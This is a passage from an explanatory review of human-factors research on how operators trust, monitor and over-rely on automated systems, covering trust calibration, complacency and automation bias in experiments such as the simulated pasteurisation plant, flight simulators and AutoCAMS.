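Trust affects reliance, and reliance in turn affects trust, because relying on a system changes what the operator can learn about it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe this loop with equations and contrast two cases. Air traffic controllers can see how their radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but nobody can find out whether a photocopier sorts pages properly without using the sorter. Automatic pump control is like the sorter, so an operator who distrusts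 it and runs the pump by hand gets no evidence that could restore the trust.

Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. Suppose two operators trust a controller almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to switch it on. If it works well, her trust rises and she keeps using it, while her colleague continues by hand and learns nothing about how it performs. Lee and See think this may explain why operators differ so much in their trust, and why some end up using a controller all the time and others never.

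The loop can also sustain too much trust. Operators may check a system less often when they trust it highly, so they miss occasional faults and come to trust it even more. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver had already failed, but each hour without apparent trouble would have given the officers another reason to trust it.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the grounds for trusting a system into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why it was built and whether the operator is using it as its designers intended.

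The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had reason to trust the navigation system based on its performance, because it had worked well in routine conditions. They probably knew too little about its process, or how it worked, to see that the position alarm could not detect when the receiver had lost the satellite signal, and they could not have learned this from the system's good performance in normal conditions.

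Trust based on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust based on one. Understanding the process also helps people tolerate faults. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered operators' trust more than a large but constant error, because operators can learn to correct the latter.

Muir, who did some of the earliest work on trust in machines, expected it to develop as it does between people, based first on predictable behaviour, then on dependability, and finally on faith. The experiments by Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation part II*, instead suggested that faith matters early. Their participants had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of it at work. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on the information people have at the time, rather than passing through fixed stages. A new operator usually has a manual and some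 training, but no experience of the system's reliability.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish several ways in which an operator's trust can match a system's capabilities or fail to. *Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust may lead to misuse and too little to disuse. *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is poor if a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. *Functional specificity* means trusting each function or mode according to its own capability, and *temporal specificity* means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes.

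An invented example shows why trust can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. A plant has a fault-diagnosis aid that is right 95% of the time during steady running but only 60% of the time during start-up. Four-fifths of its diagnoses come during steady running, so it is right 88% of the time overall. The operators know that without the aid they are right 80% of the time in either mode. Each operator follows the aid whenever they expect it to be right more often than that.

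| Operator | Expects the aid to be right in steady running | Expects the aid to be right in start-up | Main weakness | Final diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 88% | No functional specificity | 88% |
| B | 89% | 84% | Poor resolution | 88% |
| C | 75% | 40% | Poor calibration | 80% |
| D | 95% | 60% | None | 92% |

Operator A estimates the aid's average accuracy correctly, but trusts it 7 points too little in steady running and 28 points too much in start-up. B thinks the aid's accuracy differs by 5 points between the two modes, when the real difference is 35. A and B both follow the aid during start-up, when they would do better without it. C judges the difference correctly but underestimates the aid's accuracy by 20 points in each mode, and so never uses it. D follows the aid in steady running, works alone during start-up, and makes the fewest errors.

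Suppose a sensor clogs one morning, and the aid's accuracy in steady running falls to 70% until someone cleans the sensor that evening. If D judges the aid by its monthly record, D will follow it all day and do worse than if D worked alone. To avoid this, D also needs temporal specificity, which means adjusting trust as the aid's reliability changes over time.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated pasteurisation plant

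The best-known experiments on how trust changes come from Lee and Neville Moray. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant, with conventional automatic controllers, for two hours a day on three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could switch whenever they liked. From time to time one subsystem failed, whether it was under manual or automatic control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the work by hand.

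Gao and Lee describe a later version in which the subsystems were a juice pump, a steam pump and a heater. The operator had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recirculating it. The simulation used realistic heat transfer equations and included time lags, so operators had to act before they could see the full effect of their earlier actions.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his dissertation, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Gao and Lee express this gradual change in an equation. Leaving out random variation, it is

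*T*(now) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(before) + *s* × *B*

where *T* is trust, *B* is what the operator currently believes the automation can do, and *s* is the weight of new information. They set *s* at 0.5, a value that had fitted the data from an earlier study of a similar task.

Suppose trust and belief both stand at 90 out of 100, and a fault lowers belief to 30 for one trial. Trust falls to 60. If belief then returns to 90, trust climbs to 75, 82.5 and about 86 over the next three trials. If the fault continues instead and belief stays at 30, trust falls to 60, 45 and 37.5, and keeps falling more and more slowly.

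Even when a fault was permanent, the operators' trust declined only until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. In the equation, *B* rises although the fault remains, because operators come to judge the automation by what they can achieve with it. Trust did not recover completely when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was working.

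Lee's second experiment also examined self-confidence. Operators with low trust and high self-confidence tended to use manual control, while those with high trust and low self-confidence tended to use automatic control. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. Results were similar in a third experiment with different faults, where the individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to automation.

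Those percentages do not measure the effect of trust alone. Gao and Lee point out that, besides individual biases, the model included how much the operator had used the automatic control before. An operator who has run a pump by hand in one trial will probably do so in the next, so a model that includes past use can fit well even if trust adds only a little.

A conference paper from the same research, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), casts doubt on the simple comparison between trust and self-confidence. It reports that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances impaired their manual control. The others kept control by hand even when it led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. Poor results by hand should lower self-confidence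 and so encourage a switch. The loop in Lee and See's model may partly explain why so few switched, because operators working by hand could not see whether the controllers would do better.

Inertia may explain the rest. Dzindolet and colleagues say that Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after failures. In the later experiment that Gao and Lee analyse, 24 people ran the plant in four-minute trials, and most used automatic control for either the whole trial or none of it. Gao and Lee therefore assume that operators switch only when the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold.

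With that threshold, their equations accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four conditions of the experiment. When they removed the threshold in one condition, the figure fell from 79% to 6%. They chose some of the settings to fit these data, so the equations have not yet been shown to predict the behavior of anyone other than the 24 participants.

The same experiment also shows that better information can help people calibrate their trust. Some participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The first group's trust was better calibrated.

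Research outside the original laboratory also supports a role for self-confidence. Lee and See cite a study of drivers by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997), in which errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews cases in which people decide when to switch automation on. A small body of research suggests that this decision depends on trust and self-confidence together rather than on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty.

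Trust also seems to matter more when the partner is a machine than when it is a person. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people hand over a pump in a simulated plant either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when people knew they were dealing with automation. One possible reason is that they felt responsible for whatever a machine did, but felt they shared responsibility with a human colleague.

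### Dzindolet's framework of misuse and disuse

Comparing a system's ability with one's own works only if both estimates are reasonable, and Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people often misjudge both. Dzindolet's group treats the operator and the aid as a team with one nonhuman member, and looks for the causes of misuse and disuse in psychological research on human teams.

Their framework has cognitive, social and motivational parts. On the cognitive side, an operator may use the aid's answer as a shortcut instead of working through the evidence. On the social side, operators compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. On the motivational side, people often work less hard in a group when their own contribution seems unnecessary, and an operator may do the same with an aid that seems more capable, especially when tired, bored or busy.

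To find out what people expect, the researchers showed students photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. The students saw each picture for about three-quarters of a second and had to say whether it contained a camouflaged soldier. The researchers told some students that they would have help from a "contrast detector", which they described as a computer routine that looked for signs of a person. They told others that they would see a previous participant's answers. The students were also told that neither source of help was perfect.

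Before starting, the students predicted that, on average, the detector would make 14.19 errors in 200 pictures and the human 46.17, which means they expected the detector to be right about 93% of the time and the human about 77%. A detector that was right 90% of the time would make 20 errors and so would disappoint them. Lee and See, citing later work by Dzindolet's group, say that people who expect perfect automation may stop using it once they find it is imperfect.

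Muir and Moray's experiments in a simulated plant fit this explanation. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's performance. But visible errors do not always lead people to reject a system. Lee and See cite work by Riley (1994) in which people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

High expectations of a machine also don't guarantee that people will choose its answers over their own. In some of the experiments with photographs, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. After 200 pictures, they chose whether to be paid for the detector's answers or their own, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly picked trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

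Participants also gave reasons other than trust. In one experiment, only 23% explained their choice by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves. Among students who had learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71% said relying on it would not earn them more. Some felt a moral obligation to be paid for their own work, a reason given by 44% when the alternative was a human and 17% when it was a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues also suggest that people like to feel in control.

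The results were different when students saw the detector's answer before deciding. Their chance of error was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, so misuse was more common than disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the change to the order in which people saw the answers, because people can use the detector's answer as a shortcut only if they see it first. But people also made different decisions in the two procedures, accepting or rejecting advice about a single picture in one and staking their payment on a whole set of answers in the other. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

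The motivational part of the framework is the least certain. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people who care a lot about an outcome will work hard at the task themselves, so disuse could be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the photograph experiments. These predictions conflict because they usually take effort to mean doing the task by hand. A motivated operator could also put that effort into checking the aid, which should reduce both misuse and disuse.

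### Does high trust lead to poor monitoring?

If excessive trust causes misuse, operators who trust a system highly should miss more of its failures. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that trust affects how often they monitor the system. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. But monitoring reliable automation less often may be sensible, as Moray and Inagaki argue.

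Lee and See leave open why operators missed failures. Excessive trust may explain it, as may a cycle in which trust reduces monitoring and so produces more trust. But the operators may also have been dividing their attention well. Workload matters too, since people detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task.

People who tend to be complacent about automation can still be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who measured this tendency with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See compare this with findings that people who readily trust others are no more gullible and may be better at judging who deserves trust.

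The experiment does not rule out a link between trust and poor monitoring, because the questionnaire measured a general attitude, while the model concerns trust in a particular system at a particular time. Measuring trust in the particular system might still not separate cause from effect, because operators who rarely check it will notice few faults and so have little reason to trust it less. A stronger test would change operators' trust without changing the system or their workload, and compare their monitoring with a stated standard.

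### Why stated trust and behaviour can diverge

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether pilots' reported trust matched their use of automation. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes in a simulator with conventional automation. In each trial they handled communications, monitored instruments, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation when they wished, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell too low. The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial.

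Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust in the system, but neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation on. The automation's reliability, which the researchers set at 70% in some trials and 90% in others, did not predict this either. The task mattered much more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and instrument monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

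This result challenges the idea that asking people how much they trust a system predicts their reliance on it, but it is weaker evidence against Lee and See's model. With 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. The researchers also did not measure how confident the aviators were of doing each task by hand, although Lee's experiments suggest that trust has to be compared with self-confidence.

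The questions were also less specific than the behaviour, because each aviator gave one rating for the whole system but decided separately about each of the four tasks. An aviator who trusted the automation to manage resources but not to handle radio messages might give the system a middling score. Lee and See report evidence that operators make such distinctions, since a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A researcher who wants to predict whether an operator will hand a pump over to automatic control should therefore ask about trust in that pump's controller.

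People's answers to even a precise question about trust will not always predict what they do. An operator may know that a controller has become more reliable but stay with manual control because the difference is too small to prompt a switch. Others, like the bank analyst Zuboff interviewed, have no practical alternative to a system they distrust. Some clinicians accept advice that they say they do not trust. By contrast, most of the students Dzindolet studied refused to stake their payment on a detector they knew had outperformed them.

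## Why do operators stop checking a system that usually works?

Operators tend to stop checking a reliable system when they also have manual work to do. People can attend closely to only a few things at once. A neglected manual task soon goes wrong, while an automated one usually keeps running, so operators shift their attention to the manual work. The result is usually called complacency, which automation researchers define as monitoring a system less than a stated standard requires, so that operators may miss its failures. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests smugness or laziness.

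*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that operators become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. The experiments described here all used conventional or simulated automation, not present-day AI.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, offered what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants manually performed a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automatic monitor watched the engine for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the monitor missed.

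The researchers varied the monitor's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

People using an automated monitor with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation.

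Steady behaviour itself seems to make people stop looking, even when the system is steadily bad, whereas a monitor that changes every ten minutes keeps giving them reasons to look again. Some people in the constant-reliability condition had a monitor that was always poor, so they had more failures to catch than people whose monitor was poor only half the time. They were not more alert, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation.

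When the participants had only the engine to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the monitor's reliability was constant. This is the best evidence in the experiment against laziness as the explanation, because a lazy operator should be at least as lazy with one task as with three, and watching a gauge for half an hour is duller than flying. The participants were able to catch the failures, but mostly stopped doing so when they also had to track a marker and manage fuel.

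The same finding may explain why an earlier experiment found no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display, with or without a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on a collision course. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, and the researchers found no clear sign that people who had been relying on it became worse at detecting conflicts. Participants had only the display to watch, so the result fits the view that complacency requires competing work. But it is weak evidence that complacency doesn't exist, because two failures per person gave the researchers few chances to see a difference.

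### A single failure

Few pilots would keep using an engine monitor that failed several times an hour, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) ran a more realistic test in which the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks noticed the failure.

That is higher than the 33% in the constant-reliability condition of 1993, but the two figures measure different things. The 1993 figure is the share of many failures that people caught, while the later one is the share of people who caught the only failure they met. A single catch or miss is weak evidence of how closely a person was monitoring, because someone who had hardly looked at the gauges might have glanced at them at the right moment.

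An operator may miss a failure because he seldom looks or because he looks without noticing it, and detection rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds, and the operator always recognises the fault if he looks during that time. He will catch about 83% of faults if he looks every 12 seconds, but only 33% if he looks every 30 seconds. That difference is about as large as the gap in the 1993 experiment, so looking less often would be enough to produce it. Looking just as often but recognising far fewer of the faults would also produce it. An alarm or a reminder might help an operator who seldom looks, but a reminder to look would do little for one who looks without noticing.

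### What air traffic controllers looked at

Another possible objection to both experiments is that the participants had no professional habit of monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers would share the decisions that keep aircraft apart, and gave the controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft.

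In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict less often with it than when they worked by hand. Their better detection by hand rules out the possibility that the conflict was simply too hard to see.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers were looking. Those who missed the conflict while using the aid had looked at the radar display less often than those who detected it. This is more direct evidence of a shift in attention than a detection rate, because the researchers could observe where controllers looked separately from whether they detected the conflict.

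The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because controllers who looked less at the radar may have trusted the aid more, or they may have been slower at their other tasks and had less time for the radar.

### Practice, experience and the position of the display

The controllers' experience did not protect them, and this seems to be true of operators generally. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is less surprising if complacency is a matter of attention. Operators who practice with a system that nearly always works mostly learn that it works. Experienced controllers have also learned to move their attention quickly to whatever needs it most, and a good aid rarely seems to need it.

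The conclusion applies to simple practice, meaning more time on the same tasks. Operators who saw the aid fail during practice would learn something different, which might help even though simple practice does not.

Another possible explanation is that people miss failures because the gauges are in the wrong place. In the 1993 simulation, the engine display was off to the side, away from the tracking task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved it to the centre of the screen and had twelve people without pilot training do the same three tasks, half with automation of constant reliability and half with automation of variable reliability. The constant-reliability group still monitored poorly, and the variable-reliability group still did not. With six people in each group, however, the experiment could not have shown whether moving the display made the difference somewhat smaller.

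Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) went further and laid the engine display over the tracking task, so anyone who was tracking had the gauges in view. People still missed failures. They were looking in the right place, but their attention was on the marker they had to follow.

This result limits what eye movements can prove. Rarely looking at a gauge is good evidence of poor monitoring, because an operator cannot read a gauge without looking at it, but looking often is much weaker evidence of good monitoring. An eye tracker on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* might well have recorded the officers looking at the receiver's warning, even though they all said they had not seen it.

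The finding also suggests that changing the layout alone may not solve the problem. Designers can display the automation's state where an operator is bound to look, which would be an improvement on many bridges and flight decks, but the operator may still not take it in.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that complacency is not a scientific explanation. It is their main example of a folk model, a common-sense account of the mind that researchers have adopted without testing it.

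First, such accounts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things someone can measure. According to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones found that writers had defined complacency in relation to boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a "low index of suspicion", among other things. These definitions don't specify what an investigator should count.

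The second complaint is that nobody can prove a folk model wrong. If a crew misses a failure, an investigator can say they were complacent and cite the missed failure as evidence. He is then inferring complacency from the same event it is supposed to explain. If the crew had noticed the failure, he would have called them vigilant on equally little evidence.

Their third complaint is that people apply these ideas outside the situations they were developed for. For example, Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done so earlier in the day without trouble. They may well have misjudged the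 risk, but they were not monitoring an automated system while doing two other tasks, so the experiments of 1993 and 1996 do not explain their decision, even though the word "complacency" is used for both.

There is also a moral objection to calling operators' behaviour complacent. Moray and Inagaki, who argued that infrequent checks can be rational (see the second section), wrote that to do so is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. The word is a reproach in ordinary English, and it remains one when an accident report reaches a court or a newspaper, even if researchers define it technically.

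In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods had criticised: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance. This distinction matters because researchers who measure a state separately from its supposed effect may find that it doesn't have that effect, which would show that a theory about it is wrong.

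The reply defends three concepts but not complacency, so it answers Dekker and Hollnagel's general charge better than their particular example. Its argument can be extended to complacency only where researchers have measured monitoring in some way other than counting missed failures.

Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the 1993 and 1996 experiments inferred poor monitoring from poor detection. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the automation's reliability and the number of tasks, and showed that detection changed with both. The attention account made a prediction that could have failed, because equally poor detection with a single task would have counted against it. An investigator who adds the word "complacency" to an accident report afterwards makes no such prediction. The experiments support a claim about the conditions in which people miss failures, and that claim does not depend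 on the word "complacency".

The study of air traffic controllers comes closer because it measured monitoring separately, by tracking eye movements. Lee's fourth experiment on the simulated pasteurisation plant also recorded how often operators monitored the automation. Neither study had a standard for how much monitoring was enough, so they can't show whether people who looked less were looking too little. Only the later process-control experiments that counted the necessary checks had both a separate measure and a standard.

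Parasuraman and Manzey's model links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) criticises the model and repeats an older warning that models of this kind are circular. The charge is fair if complacency, biased attention and lost awareness are all inferred from the same missed failure, but it is much weaker if an eye tracker has recorded the attention. Dekker is also concerned about practitioners who are accused in court of having "lost" situation awareness, as if it were an object they had been careless with.

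De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, go further, arguing that the whole field uses inconsistent terms with hardly any predictive value. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answer that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique. They cite Endsley's own analysis of 243 studies of situation awareness. Of the studies with objective measures, 89% found that these measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation is useful, but it accounts for only about 21% of the variation in performance. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, were not persuaded and describe the field in their subtitle as "still fading".

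"Thoroughly debunked" is too strong when it comes to complacency. The figures Endsley and Sasangohar cite are about situation awareness, and a good measure of situation awareness does not validate the concept of complacency.

Innes-Jones proposes that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask how people perceived a risk and how much risk they were willing to tolerate. These questions at least separate someone who did not see a danger from someone who saw it and carried on. But an investigator also has to infer perception and tolerance of risk, and could do so just as circularly from the accident. Dekker and Hollnagel propose paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. For the *Royal Majesty*, that would mean stating how often the officers compared the GPS with an independent source, how often they should have, and what else they were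 doing at the time.

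## Why do operators accept a wrong recommendation that other evidence contradicts?

In experiments that recorded what people did before they followed wrong advice, most had either left some of the evidence unread or looked at it without taking it in. Few had weighed the contrary evidence and sided with the machine. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave this tendency to overlook evidence the name automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, apply the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

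Automation bias includes both omission and commission errors, but commission errors are harder to explain. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because an alarm failed to sound, so nothing prompted him to look. A pilot who commits a commission error by following a wrong recommendation to shut down a healthy engine has been told which engine to look at, and he could check the gauges in front of him.

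Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes, which resemble the three parts of Dzindolet's framework. Following advice saves effort, people may credit the machine with more authority or skill than they have themselves, and they may share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, cites a study by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) as a parallel to this sharing of responsibility. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

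The experiments described here used conventional automation or simulated aids whose errors the researchers had arranged, not present-day AI.

### Engines, fires and ice

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots in a flight simulator conflicting signs about which of two engines was damaged. Of those with an electronic checklist, 75% followed advice to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The result for the paper checklist shows that some pilots would have made the mistake without the automation.

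Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the warning system falsely indicated a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

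That result alone is weak evidence of bias, because a burning engine is an emergency and losing a healthy one may do less harm than waiting to be sure. The pilots' later accounts are harder to defend, because many remembered confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who asks a crew whether they checked other instruments may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

Aviation Today suggests that pilots who accept a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence may doubt themselves rather than trust the computer too much. A pilot who has not been following events closely may find it easier to believe that he has missed something than that the software is wrong. This fits Lee's finding that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust.

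Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for pilots whose aircraft had picked up ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can cause the stall the pilot is trying to avoid. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) points out that pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only named the type of icing.

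These figures give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid must be to reduce stalls. If it is right in a proportion *r* of cases, pilots will stall in 0.18*r* + 0.89(1 − *r*) of them. This is below the 30% rate without the aid only when *r* is above about 0.83. An aid that is right four times out of five would therefore cause more stalls than it prevented, unless pilots learned when to disbelieve it.

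McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tried to help pilots judge when to doubt an icing aid's recommendations. They told one group only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed another group a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. The pilots with the display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. Unlike a figure for overall reliability, a confidence display can help pilots identify which recommendations to doubt, but only if confidence is usually lower when the aid is wrong.

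### Did people think the machine knew better?

Skitka tested the proposed causes on eighty students, using a simpler flight task. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges moved into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended which button to press. They knew the monitor could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

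Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students did not think the monitor was infallible. On average, they estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They followed the monitor even though they underrated it, which counts against a simple version of the authority explanation.

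Differences between students give the idea some support. Students who believed that following the monitor made them more accurate tended to follow more wrong instructions (correlation 0.59), as did those who believed it had taken over some of their responsibility (0.66). However, the students reported these beliefs after the session, so those who had followed the monitor most may have been describing their own behaviour rather than its cause.

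If every event mattered equally, the monitor was still useful overall, even with the errors. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 without it. They could have done better still by looking at the gauges on the same screen.

Skitka then ran a study in which participants did not have to check the gauges themselves. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Their average choice was 0.01, on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), which suggests that they were not discounting the gauges. Most followed whichever source was more reliable.

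Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from failing to seek out other evidence. The scenarios only partly support this, because the students read a few lines of text that stated the reliabilities, and had no marker to track or other work to do. They showed no preference for computers in these calm conditions, but busy people might respond differently to a gauge that contradicts the recommendation.

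Two further scenarios revealed a different bias, a preference for action. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other source showed no problem. The average choice leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown, by 0.36 when it was the computer and 0.38 when it was the gauges. The preference was stronger when students had been told that inaction could release radioactivity. Decision aids usually recommend action, so some apparent deference to a machine may be a preference for action.

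### Not looking, not taking in, and discounting

To find out why a person followed wrong advice, a researcher has to know which evidence the person looked at and how they interpreted it. Manzey and colleagues recorded both in two experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated control-room task in which the operator looks after a space capsule's life-support system. When a fault occurs, the operator has to identify its cause and order the right repair. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on its tank, meter or graph, and then appears for ten seconds, so the computer log records which readings each person opened.

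The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. Meanwhile, the operator had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours and passed a test on the faults. One group of 14 then worked without an aid. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and for some groups it also recommended the necessary actions or carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and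 the next one incorrectly.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The evidence was clear enough to identify the fault, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid did so. Seven of the 18 had not finished checking the readings, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Students who noticed the contradiction but decided to follow the aid anyway would probably have paused over it. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that those who missed the error had looked at the readings without noticing the contradiction.

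They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. This time only 11 students followed the aid.

| Route to the error | What the log and answers show | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The student left at least one necessary reading unopened | 7 | 6 |
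| Looking without taking in | The student opened everything but could not report the contradiction | 11, together with discounting | 4 |
| Discounting | The student opened everything, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | Not measured separately | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the contradictory information without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. Like the pilots who remembered signs of fire, they reported what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid.

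Some of these students may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it, because they answered after committing to the aid's diagnosis. That would make the second and third routes harder to tell apart. But the questions were not too hard, since 73 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The unchanged viewing times in the first experiment, which don't depend on memory, also suggest inattention.

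The proportions are much less certain than the existence of the three routes, because the proportions are based on 29 people in all. The overall error rate also varied widely between two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, with 21% of participants following a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other.

### Was complete checking a fair standard?

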